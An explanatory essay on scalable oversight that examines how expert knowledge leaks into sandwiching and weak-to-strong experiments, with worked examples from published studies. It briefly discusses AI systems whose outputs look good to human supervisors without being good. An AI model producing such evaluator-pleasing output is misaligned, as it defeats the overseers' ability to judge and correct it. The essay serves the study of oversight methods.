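# Information leakage in sandwiching experiments on scalable oversight, and protocols that exclude it

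## What a sandwiching experiment is

A sandwiching experiment tests how well people can supervise an AI model that knows more about a task than they do. People without the relevant expertise try to get expert-quality work out of the model, and experts then judge the result. Researchers use these experiments to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems in ways that still work when the systems outperform their supervisors. The test is informative only if the experts' knowledge did not help produce the result. Leakage occurs whenever that knowledge reaches the model, the participants or the method before the final evaluation, and it can raise a score without leaving any sign.

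### Supervision that nobody can check

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works when the raters can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human raters could not reliably tell whether such code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

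A better way to supervise that model would be hard to test. Nobody could check the outcome directly, because by assumption nobody can recognise a correct answer. Waiting for the consequences would expose failures, but only after they had harmed people. We would learn little from a trial on a task that everyone can check, since ordinary rating would have been enough there.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a way around this in 2021. Models of the time probably had the knowledge to surpass some people, though not everyone, at open-ended tasks like giving advice. Her example was health advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so it could plausibly have given better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. By default, though, it continued the prompt the way some random internet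 user might. That left a gap between what the model could do and what people could get it to do. Doctors knew more than the model, so they could judge afterwards whether an attempt to close the gap had worked.

Cotra proposed to "sandwich" a model between people who are less capable than it at a task and people who are more capable, and then to look for ways of helping the first group reproduce the second group's judgments. For instance, expert software engineers might train a coding model with demonstrations and feedback. The researchers would then try to match its performance using a process that people who cannot code can carry out. For translation between English and French, the more capable group would be bilingual speakers, and the less capable group would be people who are fluent in one language and have at most a dictionary for the other. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a later paper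 on scalable oversight, credits Cotra with the technique but traces an earlier form of it to work by Irving and Askell in 2019.

### The three parties and the two loops

The proposal was still untested when Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned it into an explicit experimental design. It has three parties:

- The experts have all the skills and knowledge they need to oversee the model on the task, and they make a good-faith effort to do so. Their supervision marks the upper limit of what supervision could achieve. They serve only as a reference.
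- The model has most or all of the skills the task requires but does not reliably apply them. When someone simply asks it to do the task, it performs much worse than the experts.
- The participants understand what the task is and want it done well, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge. Without help they can neither do the task reliably nor oversee a model that is doing it. Their job is to get reliable work out of the model, and also to reach justified confidence that they have done so.

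The description of the model depends on a distinction between capability and alignment. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning (further training) on a moderate amount of high-quality task data, makes it perform well. They reason that so little data could not have taught the skill from scratch, so the model must already have had most of it. They call a model misaligned if it is capable in this sense but performs poorly when given the task with no examples. The high-quality data used to demonstrate capability will usually come from experts, so a copy of the model trained on that data belongs with the reference, and the participants need a copy that has not been trained on it.

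The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the participants try to align the model, check the result and try again. In the health example, non-clinicians might ask the model the same question in many different ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues suggest this as a first thing to try, with no guarantee that it will work. The loop ends when the participants believe that the model is aligned and performs satisfactorily. Nobody confirms this for them, because nobody could in the situation the experiment imitates.

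Then the experts review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model they have carefully supervised themselves. This separates errors caused by the participants' weaker oversight from errors that supervision could not fix. Suppose the participants' model gives sound advice in 70 cases out of 100. If the same model under doctors' supervision gives sound advice in 72, the participants' lack of expertise made little difference, and most of the remaining errors are beyond what supervision could fix. If it gives sound advice in 95, the participants' method of oversight fell 25 cases short of what expert supervision achieved.

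In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to revise the oversight method, then run the inner loop again. After enough rounds, they should be able to say whether any method of the type under study works well enough for the task and, if none does, how often the methods fail and how much harm the failures would do. The eventual aim is a technique that lets people get the inner loop right on the first attempt, on many different tasks, without a verdict from the outer loop, because overseers of a system that outperforms every expert would have no outer loop.

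In their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues relaxed this design in two ways. Participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it or inspect its internals, and existing answer keys to multiple-choice questions replaced live experts. The second change makes experiments much cheaper but gives up part of the comparison described above, because researchers can't tell from an answer key how well the model would have done under the best expert supervision.

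### What a suitable task needs

A task suits a sandwiching experiment only if researchers have a metric they can trust and a model that can do better than the people who will supervise it. The metric comes either from experts or from some other source of ground truth (the answers that count as correct when researchers score the result). One way to confirm that the model is capable enough is to train a copy directly on the trusted metric and measure how well it performs, though this can be expensive.

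The task must also leave room to improve on ordinary training with the participants' ratings. If that training already gets close to the best achievable score, the experiment can't show that a better method helps. The shortfall should come mainly from the training signal, since a model that is merely too weak for the task poses no oversight problem. In the milder version of this requirement, a larger model would score higher, but so would a model of the same size with a better signal. In the stricter version, models stay far below the best achievable score however large they get, because they are learning the wrong thing. Tasks that meet the stricter version are closer to the future problem but harder to find. It also helps if the researchers have a reasonably simple plan that they expect to beat ordinary training.

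These requirements can conflict. For example, in a task with questions about a long document, each participant is allowed to see only a snippet of about 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), while the model sees everything. The metric is excellent, because anyone who reads the full document can mark the answers. But the model has an advantage only because the researchers withheld the text. There may also be little room for improvement, because a bigger model will probably do better whatever the participants contribute, and oversight is too easy when one short passage can settle a question.

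### Two ways of making people non-expert

The most natural approach is to recruit participants who lack the knowledge. Bowman and colleagues did this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests at high-school, undergraduate and professional level. Most people have never studied most of the subjects. This resembles the situation researchers worry about, in which a model has facts and concepts that its supervisors lack.

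The other way is to limit the time or reading material of people who could otherwise do the task. For their second task, Bowman and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Any college-educated English speaker should be able to answer the questions after reading the story, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes. The participants got five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

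Limits like these are convenient because researchers know exactly what the participants are missing, and an "expert" is just a similar person with more time, but they also make the analogy more strained. Someone who has not finished a story still understands every sentence in it and can check a quotation by searching for it, whereas a lay person who reads a claim about drug interactions may have no comparable way to check it.

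With either approach, the researchers have to verify that the participants really are non-experts. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each task, and in each group one person was too skilled to count as a non-expert. Working without the model, one scored 84 percent on MMLU, where the others averaged 57, and the other scored 89 percent on QuALITY, where the others averaged 49. Both also beat the model's best result. The researchers could not rule out cheating but thought it more likely that the two were exceptionally good at trivia and speed-reading. They excluded both from the analysis, which kept the participants less capable than the model. As they acknowledge, this also introduced a selection effect, because dropping the strongest people makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help adds nothing.

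### Models in the participants' place

Experiments with people are slow because a single question can take a participant tens of minutes of hard thinking, and a new procedure usually needs several pilots before it works. Researchers have therefore started to use models in some of the human roles.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three roles in a study of non-experts who want a website and have to specify what it should do. The model writes a requirements document, and the expert only evaluates how well it matches what the user intended. In the main experiments, however, one language model plays the user and another scores the document against a checklist. The simulated user works from the full intended requirements, which are also the source of the checklist. This doesn't straightforwardly leak expert knowledge, since users are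 supposed to know what they intend, but real users with a half-formed wish would not start with a complete specification. Zhou and colleagues partly address this concern by checking the simulator against interactions with real users.

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the version that Burns and colleagues introduced, there is no conversation at all. A weaker model takes the participants' place and supplies the training labels. The procedure has three steps:

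1. Fine-tune a small model on ground truth. This is the weak supervisor, and its accuracy is the weak score. It then labels a fresh set of examples, with whatever mistakes it makes.
2. Fine-tune a strong model on those labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the strong model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the ceiling score, a stand-in for everything the strong model can do on the task.

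Burns and colleagues note the resemblance to sandwiching, which uses weak and strong humans. The ceiling corresponds to the model that the experts align under their own supervision. What matters is how far the strong model climbs from the weak score towards the ceiling, and they measure this as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

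If the weak supervisor gets 60 percent of the answers right, the strong model gets 70 percent after training on its labels, and the ceiling is 80 percent, PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, so weak supervision closed half of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on ground truth. PGR is negative if the strong model does worse than its supervisor.

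PGR is a ratio, so an error in any of the three scores changes it. If a badly tuned ceiling run had stopped at 75 percent, the same strong model would have a PGR of 0.67 without having learned anything more. Errors have a larger effect when the gap is narrow. With two points between the weak score and the ceiling, a one-point error in the weak-to-strong score changes PGR by 0.5.

The measure is still in use. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.23 for two human researchers who spent seven days refining existing methods, and 0.97 for nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on the same problem for five more days.

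Researchers can run such experiments with any pair of models on almost any task, without recruiting anyone. But a weak model may be a poor substitute for a person. Burns and colleagues themselves warn that weak models may make different kinds of errors from humans. Some direct evidence for caution now comes from a related setting, where a judge decides after hearing AI models argue. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate significantly improved the accuracy of human judges, while its effect on weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvement to decline. Also, if two models talking to each other differ only in ability, the weaker one's best policy is to hand over the whole task and accept the answer, which involves no oversight.

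### A doctor's corrections

In the health example, a group of lay people rates a model's advice, and the researchers train the model on the ratings. A doctor who is due to evaluate the final result looks through a batch of ratings early, notices that the group has approved several dangerous drug doses, and corrects those ratings. The researchers add the corrected ratings to the training data. The finished model gives good advice, and the panel of doctors confirms this in its evaluation.

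The panel is right about the model, but the experiment now shows what lay people can do with a doctor correcting them, rather than on their own, and no equivalent of that doctor will exist for a model that outperforms every doctor. Discarding the questions the doctor corrected would not solve the problem, because a model that has learned from a few corrected doses may also answer differently about drugs that nobody corrected. If the corrections lifted the result in the earlier example from 70 to 76 percent, the share of the gap recovered would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and readers could not tell from that figure what caused the increase. To find out how much the doctor contributed, the researchers would have to train the model again on the lay people's original ratings.

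## What counts as leakage

The doctor who corrected the ratings broke the exclusion rule, under which experts and their data may be used only to judge a result, not to produce it. Cotra's 2021 proposal came close to stating this rule. She wanted a training procedure that did not rely on the researchers' own understanding of the subject in ways that would not carry over to other subjects. She also thought that participants' tools should not draw on the more capable group's expertise. But each of her examples begins by training a model on experts' demonstrations and feedback. That step only sets the standard to match, though a reader could easily mistake it for part of the method.

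Alignment researcher John Wentworth made the rule explicit in a comment on the proposal, writing that the experts must be "completely and totally absent from the training process" and that no data from them should enter training. He thought this requirement made the problem interesting, and he expected many readers to miss it. Cotra agreed and wrote that she should have emphasised it more as a major goal.

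Bowman and colleagues set a broader rule in their experimental design. Participants may not use any "help or input (including preexisting written materials)" from the experts, who take part only at the end of each cycle, as evaluators. In the health example, participants may not ask a clinician or look anything up in the medical literature. The broader wording matters because some participants only talk to a model and never train it, so a ban that covered only training would let them read a pharmacology textbook between questions. Otherwise, participants may use the model however they like, and potentially outside resources too.

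Without the rule against using the experts' information, there would be little left to solve. Another commenter on the proposal worried that the problem would be too easy for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of good output. To get expert medical advice from GPT-3, one could fine-tune it on a collection of such advice, or train it to predict both the advice and a score for its quality, then ask for advice with a high score. Cotra replied that imitation would not be enough where a model could do better than the people it imitates. That is a good answer for the long run, but in a sandwiching experiment the experts outperform the model by design, so imitating them would work well. She also answered that the less capable group has to reproduce the experts' training signal without using any of the experts' information, which rules out training on the collection of expert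 advice. As a further commenter suggested, the important thing may be to get answers out of the model without first putting them in.

### Why experts may only judge

The argument for the rule has three steps:

1. Overseers will eventually have to supervise models that outperform every expert, so no expert will be able to correct the model for them.
2. If a method succeeded because experts contributed, its success does not show that the method would work without them.
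3. So if an experiment is supposed to tell us about that future case, experts may judge its result but may not contribute to it.

The claim that there will be no experts means that nobody will know more about the task than the model does. When a model outperforms every doctor, its overseers will presumably still use doctors and medical textbooks. In the experiment, the participants' knowledge represents everything people will know by then, and the experts' additional knowledge represents what nobody will know. The rule therefore excludes only that additional knowledge, and participants may use whatever they already understand.

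In some fields, people may also still be able to judge work that they could not have produced. One commenter doubted that a model could invent a recipe for a room-temperature superconductor that looked right to people but did not work. The commenter thought that what looks good in mathematics, physics and chemistry tends to work, and was more concerned about biology and anything to do with society. Where people can judge such work, the argument for excluding experts is weaker, but the experiment is also less necessary, because overseers can check the outcome.

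A result can still be informative when an expert's help has leaked into the experiment. If a method fails even with a doctor's help, it would probably have failed without it, so leakage undermines negative results much less than positive ones. Researchers who know how large a leak was can also subtract its effect.

If an experiment succeeds with leaked information, we can't tell whether the model had any knowledge for the participants to draw out. Two models could be trained on the same mixture of sound and unsound medical claims, and one might learn which claims are sound while the other learns only that people make all of them. A commenter raised the second possibility for GPT-3 and concluded that nobody could then get good advice from it without an external filter for truth. A doctor's ratings are such a filter. With enough of them, both models might end up giving good advice, but lay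 people on their own could have succeeded only with the model that had already learned which claims are sound.

Expert judging can leak information. A verdict given after all the work is finished cannot affect that work, but researchers begin each new pass through the outer loop with something they learned from the experts. Bowman and colleagues' design accepts this during development. Only the last judgment, after which nobody changes anything, avoids it.

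### Why impressive results deserve suspicion

Wentworth also insisted on the rule because he thought the most likely failure in this area of research was a system that looks good to its human supervisors without being good. A project that measures its success entirely by human feedback would be especially prone to this, and would also produce the most impressive demonstrations, because its outputs have been selected for impressing people. Sandwiching attracted him because it addresses this failure directly, but he expected the same thing to happen among the researchers. Making something that looks impressive is much easier than solving a hard problem, so most of the impressive-looking solutions to the sandwiching problem would probably avoid the hard part, and all of them would if nobody can solve the problem. He thought there was an 80 percent chance that, without major conceptual progress,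 nobody can find a solution that carries over between subjects.

Cotra accepted that the problem might require conceptual progress, but she thought that attempts to solve it could produce some. She disagreed with Wentworth about which results would impress people, and expected a group that really succeeded at sandwiching to look significantly more impressive to mainstream machine-learning researchers than one that had only collected human feedback. She traced the disagreement to Wentworth's assumption that the problem might be too hard for anyone to solve. Few people had worked on it, and she thought it could be anywhere from "pretty easy" to "very hard".

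Wentworth replied that people have worked on very similar problems for centuries. For example, a business owner draws up a contract with a lawyer. She has a rough idea of what she wants but knows little law, while the lawyer knows the law but not what she wants. The owner corresponds to the participants and the lawyer to the model. The expert corresponds to a business owner who is also trained in contract law, and Wentworth would expect her to get a much better contract. He had seen the same pattern when comparing product designers who can code with those who can't, and mortgage customers who understand mortgages with those who don't.

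These examples are evidence that the gap persists under ordinary conditions, but those conditions limit what the owner can do. A lawyer charges by the hour, so the owner can't ask him the same question in fifty different ways, or make him forget the conversation and start again, as participants can with a model. In a reply to Wentworth, another researcher suggested that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do just as well as one who was already an expert, and that something equivalent might be feasible with AI. But the owner would spend that year reading what experts had written, and if a model outperforms every expert, there will be no such books about what only the model has learned. The suggestion therefore works only if the owner can work out by thinking what he would otherwise have learned by reading. The researcher had in mind schemes that imitate a very large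 team of copies of the owner, each handling a small piece of the question. Such schemes depend on being able to divide hard questions into manageable pieces, and their supporters in the same discussion said they did not know whether this would work.

The exchange didn't settle how hard the problem is, and in a later discussion Cotra described herself as still fairly optimistic about sandwiching. But the warning about impressive results applies even if the problem is solvable. Suppose 100 teams attempt a sandwiching task. Five solve it, and another 15 get equally high scores because some expert knowledge reached their model without anyone noticing. Three quarters of the impressive results are then due to leaks, even though nobody cheated. Cotra expected a real success to stand out, but it would do so only if readers could tell the 5 from the 15, which they can't do from the scores alone.

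### A causal test

The rule is clear about a doctor who rewrites ratings, but there are many less obvious cases, and neither the exchange between Wentworth and Cotra nor Bowman and colleagues' paper gives a general way to decide them. The following test does not come from the literature. It restates the argument for the rule as a question about an experiment:

*If the experts' answers had been different, would anything that reached the model or the participants before the final evaluation have changed?*

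A sandwiching experiment has leakage if different expert answers would have changed anything that reaches the participants, other than the final score. This includes the method they use, so a change in the researchers' instructions or tools counts.

For instance, if doctors believed the safe dose of a drug was twice what they now think it is, but the drug's effects were the same, the doctor who looked through the ratings early would have left some of them unchanged. The model would then have trained on different data, so her corrections were a leak. A panel that sees the model's advice only after the participants have finished would have marked some answers differently, but the advice would have been the same, so the panel's marking is not a leak.

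The test for leakage is whether a path exists, regardless of how much a contribution helped or whether anyone intended it. A single corrected rating is enough to count as leakage, and its effect on the score has to be measured separately.

A definition of leakage needs a starting point. Lay people know that some medicines shouldn't be taken with alcohol because doctors have been telling them so for decades. If we traced every belief back far enough, we would find an expert behind most of them, and every experiment would count as leaking. The sensible starting point is when the participants arrive. What they know by then counts as their own knowledge, and their score without the model's help shows how well they do with it. The model is a harder case because its pretraining text contains a great deal of expert writing, and the experiment is supposed to measure how well the participants can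 draw on what the model learned from it.

The test also treats the choice of task as fixed. Researchers may use expert data to check that a model is capable of a task, and might have chosen a different task if the experts had answered differently. Participants learn nothing from this choice about how to answer a question, but the conclusion then applies only to tasks on which the model is known to be capable.

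### Agreement with experts is not evidence of leakage

Close agreement between the model's answers and the experts' can't be used to detect leakage, because a successful experiment also produces it. If lay people get a model to report what it knows about drugs, its answers will match the doctors' wherever both are right. Agreement in 95 cases out of 100 could come from patient questioning or from a leaked answer key. Low agreement doesn't rule out leakage either, since a leak may raise a score from 40 to only 50.

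Shared mistakes are better evidence of leakage than shared correct answers. A teacher who suspects two students of copying compares their wrong answers, because two students who know the material will both get a question right, but they are unlikely to make the same unusual error independently. A mistake shared by the model and the doctors may still come from a common source. Bowman and colleagues note that language models have memorised plenty of dated and debunked medical research, and some doctors may have learned from the same papers. Establishing leakage therefore requires finding out what information passed from the experts to the rest of the experiment.

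### Goals and test questions

Participants lack expertise, but they know what they want from the task, so they may supply the goal. The business owner may tell her lawyer that she cares more about being able to leave the deal than about the price, and a patient may tell a model that she would accept more pain to keep a clear head. Both statements pass the causal test, because neither would change if lawyers or doctors held different views about their subjects. Participants may also contribute ordinary reasoning. For example, a participant with no medical training can notice that a model has given two incompatible answers to the same question.

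Leakage also differs from benchmark contamination, in which test questions appear in a model's training data, so that the score partly reflects memory. Leakage concerns the experts' knowledge of the task rather than particular test items. The two overlap when a published answer key ends up in the training text, but either can occur alone. If a model has read the test questions without any answers, the test is contaminated but no expert's answer has reached the model. Leakage occurs without contamination when a doctor corrects ratings on practice questions that have nothing in common with the test.

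Writing new questions, the usual remedy for contamination, does not stop this sort of leak, because the doctor's influence carries over to the new questions. A precaution against one problem can therefore leave the other in place. Bowman and colleagues, for example, took all their questions from the portions of the two datasets that researchers are free to read during development, because they were running many pilots and talking at length with their participants, and the field has a norm against researchers reading test data. Their choice kept the test portions uncontaminated for other researchers, but it did not affect whether experts' answers reached the participants, who saw the correct answer after each question.

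### Hard cases

Bowman and colleagues' wording rules out textbooks. A textbook is also a leak by the causal test, because doctors with different views would have written a different book. But one of Cotra's examples, a translation task, seems to allow something similar by letting participants use a dictionary. Bilingual people write dictionaries, so a dictionary is also a leak by the causal test. Researchers might still accept it as part of the participants' starting equipment if they announce it in advance and also give it to the participants who work without the model. The result would then apply only to people with a dictionary.

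Even this comparison does not completely remove the dictionary's influence. Someone who can hardly translate a sentence with a dictionary may still use it effectively to check a model's translation word by word, so some of the apparent benefit of working with the model would come from the dictionary's bilingual authors. A future overseer may have no dictionary for concepts that only the model has.

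A rubric written by experts can leak their knowledge even if it contains no answers. For example, a checklist for judging medical advice might ask whether the advice mentions other medicines the patient is taking. If lay raters use the checklist while they are training the model, doctors have told them where the dangers lie, which may be most of what the raters were missing. This item counts as leakage because doctors who thought drug interactions were harmless would have left it out. An item asking for short sentences does not, because no change in medical opinion would affect it. The whole checklist is harmless if only the final judges see it.

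**An expert who only says "not yet".** Suppose a doctor watches the participants and says only "not yet" until the model's advice is good enough. This is leakage even though she states no medical facts, because if her views about drugs had been different, she would have stopped the participants at a different point and they would have handed in a different model. Her responses influence the decision the participants were supposed to make for themselves, which is when to trust the model. A method that works one time in five can look reliable if an expert keeps sending people back to try again. Even if she says nothing, participants who know she would step in to stop anything dangerous can infer that the current version is safe.

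**Experts who have different values.** The commenter who worried about supervised learning also asked about moral questions. Suppose most crowd workers in an experiment oppose abortion and most of the experts support a right to it. A method that turned the workers' judgments into the experts' would count as a success, but the workers would have good reason to object to it. The experts would presumably object too if the same method, applied to them, produced conclusions that horrified them. People can disagree about such things without either side being mistaken, so the commenter concluded that sandwiching was the wrong approach to moral questions.

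Wentworth thought such disagreements mattered little for AI safety, because the values that decide between a good outcome and a disaster are mostly so obvious that people don't think of them as moral questions, such as not wanting a design for a fusion generator that someone could easily turn into a bomb. He may be right, but the disagreements still affect the experiment in the example. If the experts only judge at the end, nothing has leaked, since different expert opinions about abortion would have changed only the score. But the score then partly measures how far the participants' values are from the experts', not just what the participants failed to find out. If the researchers use the experts' moral judgments to correct the participants' along the way, that is leakage, and it also overrides the one thing the participants were entitled to decide.

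Many practical questions mix expert knowledge with personal preference. Doctors can judge whether a treatment is likely to add six months to a patient's life, but it isn't up to them whether six months are worth the side effects. Wentworth's contract example suggests how to handle such questions, because its expert is a business owner who wants the same things as the non-expert and also knows the law. Expert judges can approximate her by setting aside their own preferences and marking the advice against the participants' stated goals.

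## Feedback that tells participants the right answers

Bowman and colleagues, who ran the first sandwiching experiment with human participants, disclosed a leak in it. Participants saw the correct answer to each question as soon as they submitted their own. They could no longer change their response, but what they learned from the correct answer could affect how they handled the next question.

### The experiment

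The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited the participants for MMLU's exam questions and QuALITY's timed questions about short stories. The results cover the four people in each group who counted as non-experts. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 with no help.

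The assistant did not automatically see the question, so participants had to decide what to ask. On QuALITY, though, it had the whole story from the start. Participants could also reset the conversation, which was useful because an early mistake tended to shape the assistant's later replies. Participants rated their confidence in every answer.

This table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly:

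| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best baseline | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

For the best baseline, the model reasoned step by step 20 times, and the researchers kept the attempt that scored highest under a model of human preferences. On MMLU, the prompt also included five questions with their correct answers. The combined vote gave more weight to more confident participants. The expert figure for QuALITY comes from people with unlimited time to read, while the one for MMLU is only a guess at what a committee of experts would score.

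With the model's help, people scored about 10 points higher than the best model baseline on both tasks and closed somewhat more than half of the gap between unaided people and experts.

### What the answers took away

In the full design, participants have to decide for themselves when their method is good enough to rely on. In this experiment, they could see from the answers how well each approach was working. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that this removed one of the main difficulties of scalable oversight, but accepted the compromise so that participants could try many strategies and find out which ones worked.

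The leak also makes the participants' confidence harder to interpret, because someone who learns after every question whether she was right can adjust her confidence to match her accuracy. On average, confidence was close to accuracy: 80 percent against 75 percent on MMLU, and 75 against 77 on QuALITY. This looks like the justified confidence a sandwiching experiment is meant to produce, but we don't know how close the two would have been if participants hadn't been shown the answers.

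Even with feedback, the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent on 84 of the MMLU questions, but only 81 percent of those answers were correct. Part of this overconfidence probably comes from the voting rule, which multiplies the participants' probabilities as if their errors were independent. If the assistant has misled all four participants in the same way, the rule still raises the combined confidence, even though their agreement is not additional evidence.

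### Facts and lessons

A participant can learn from an answer either a fact about one question or a lesson that applies to many. Participants' notes contain many general lessons. On MMLU, they came to trust the assistant's statements of fact but to distrust its long chains of reasoning and especially its arithmetic, although one noted that it could do calculus. It helped to present each answer option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between them. On QuALITY, participants learned to ask the assistant for a quotation and then search for it in the story. They also found the assistant less reliable when a question was open to interpretation.

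Participants could have learned some of this without an answer key, since anyone can search for a quotation or redo a sum by hand. But a participant who doesn't know calculus can't tell whether the assistant does it well unless someone marks the answers. If she concludes from the marks that she can trust its calculus, she has learned something from the experts that she couldn't have found out herself.

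Before the first question, the researchers gave participants instructions that included strategies earlier participants had found helpful. The instructions also included a warning that the assistant would get less than three quarters of the questions right if participants simply asked it for the answers. The researchers could only have known this by comparing the assistant's answers with the key.

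Feedback can leak useful information even when it contains few bits. It takes 2 bits to pick out one of four options, so 100 answers contain at most 200 bits, which is very little compared with a textbook. But learning whether to trust the model's arithmetic takes only one bit and helps with every later calculation, whereas learning that the answer to question 37 is D takes 2 bits and will usually be no help with question 38.

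For example, suppose 20 out of 100 questions require arithmetic. The assistant gets 8 of them right, while participants who check the sums by hand get 16 right. With one bit of information from the start, that the assistant's arithmetic can't be trusted, a participant can get 8 more questions right than if she had accepted its answers. Being told all 100 correct answers, each after she has submitted her own, can raise her score only through lessons she applies to later questions.

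### Testing the defence

Bowman and colleagues gave several reasons to think that the feedback had little effect on their results. One was that both sets of questions are quite diverse, so they did not expect the answers to teach participants anything reusable about the material. This is a good reply to the worry about facts, since knowing the answer to a question on property law is unlikely to help with one on sociology. It is a much weaker reply to the worry about lessons, because participants used the same assistant for every question and could apply what they learned about it to later ones.

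The researchers also noted that participants finished all the assisted questions before starting the unassisted ones, so anything they learned should have raised the unassisted score and made the assistant look less useful. This reasoning holds for general skills, such as spotting implausible options, but not for lessons about the assistant, which can only help while the assistant is available. For example, knowing that its arithmetic is poor would raise only the assisted score, making the assistant look more useful. The order of the conditions also doesn't protect the comparison with the model baselines.

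Finally, they compared the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Two of the four MMLU participants and three of the four QuALITY participants improved, and the average gain was only 0.7 percent. Whether this is reassuring depends on how large a gain the comparison could have detected. With eight people and about 50 questions in each half, there are about 400 answers per half. If accuracy is around 76 percent and every answer is independent:

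- standard error for one half = √(0.76 × 0.24 / 400) ≈ 2.1 points
- standard error for the difference between halves = 2.1 × √2 ≈ 3 points

A 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of nearly 7. The data are compatible with no learning, but also with enough learning to account for much of the 10-point lead over the best baseline. The uncertainty may be larger than this interval suggests, because the participants in each group answered the same questions, so their errors are probably correlated.

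Comparing halves also misses lessons that participants learn early. Suppose a participant gets 65 percent right until question 10, works out when to distrust the assistant, and gets 77 percent right from then on. Her accuracy is 74.6 percent in the first half and 77 percent in the second. The lesson raised her accuracy by 12 points, but the halves differ by only 2.4. A direct test would give some participants the answers and withhold them from others.

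None of this shows that feedback had a large effect. People scored 18 points higher with the assistant than without it on MMLU and 28 points higher on QuALITY, and it would be surprising if what they learned from seeing the right answers explained all of that gain. The experiment is good evidence that a model can help people who get feedback, but it does not show how much of the benefit would remain without feedback.

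### Experts among the participants

Participants can also bring expertise into an experiment. Bowman and colleagues excluded the most skilled person from each group, which kept expert performance out of their results but may also have made the assistant look more useful. If the two excluded people had scored no higher with the assistant than without it, including them would have reduced the assistant's benefit from 18 to about 15 points on MMLU, and from 28 to about 23 on QuALITY.

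These two were easy to notice because their overall scores were so high. Partial expertise is harder to detect. A nurse could score an unremarkable 57 percent on MMLU overall and still be an expert on every medical question. Scores for each subject would help reveal this, but 100 questions spread over many subjects leave only a few for each.

Using the answer key to identify participants who are too skilled is fairly harmless, because researchers need some trusted measure of skill and this use only enforces the requirement that participants be non-experts. But using the key to select the participants who are best at overseeing the model gives the experiment an advantage that real overseers would not have, since nobody could select overseers this way if the right answers were unknown.

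### Practice on another task

Bowman and colleagues proposed that follow-up studies let participants practise on a different task from the one used for the evaluation, so that they could get used to the assistant without seeing any of the evaluation task's answers.

Practising on a different task would keep participants from learning facts about the main task and tricks that only work there. They would still learn general lessons, but that may be acceptable, because future overseers will also be able to study a model on many tasks whose answers people already know before relying on it elsewhere. Those overseers won't be able to confirm that the lessons still apply to the new task. Someone who practises on history questions may conclude that the assistant is reliable, then trust it too much on physics problems that are full of arithmetic. Participants who practise on a different task would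 face the same risk as real overseers.

The practice task has to differ from the main one in more than its questions. If participants practised on half of the MMLU questions and then took the other half as the test, most of what they had learned about the assistant would still hold, and they would have little left to judge for themselves.

### Debates with answer feedback

In experiments on debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser whose assigned answer is right half the time. The judges correspond to the participants in a sandwiching experiment, and the debaters to the model. The experiments from 2022 to 2024 all used QuALITY but differed in the feedback judges received.

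Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers whose trial arguments they had rated highly. The writers argued either for the correct answer or for a tempting wrong one, supported their case with quotations, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 crowd workers who had passed a reading test. They had 90 seconds with the story and learned immediately after answering whether they were right.

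The arguments did not help. Judges got 63 to 70 percent right with the story alone, 72 to 74 percent when they also had the quotations, and 68 to 72 percent when they had the arguments as well. Each range covers the different ways the researchers had chosen the wrong option.

This experiment also gives a rough measure of learning under feedback. Among judges who did at least 50 tasks in a condition, accuracy rose by about 4 points over time. Parrish and colleagues suggested that judges might have become more familiar with the format or found a moderately effective strategy. The gain was similar with and without arguments, so it doesn't explain the differences between those conditions. Bowman and colleagues' comparison of halves could not have reliably detected a gain of this size.

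Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments. They chose the writers by their scores on a qualifying task and gave them detailed feedback between rounds. They also kept only the 16 of 32 judges who did best in a pilot, a selection that requires an answer key. In the main task, judges saw how large a bonus they had earned after each question, so that they could learn to calibrate their confidence. Because each question had only two options, judges could infer the right answer from the bonus unless they had abstained.

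Again, the arguments didn't help. When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain, they were right 72.2 percent of the time after reading arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8 percent of the time without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since even carefully selected judges who got feedback didn't benefit from the arguments, the leaks are little reason to doubt these negative results. But feedback may also have helped the judges who saw no arguments, which could have hidden a small benefit.

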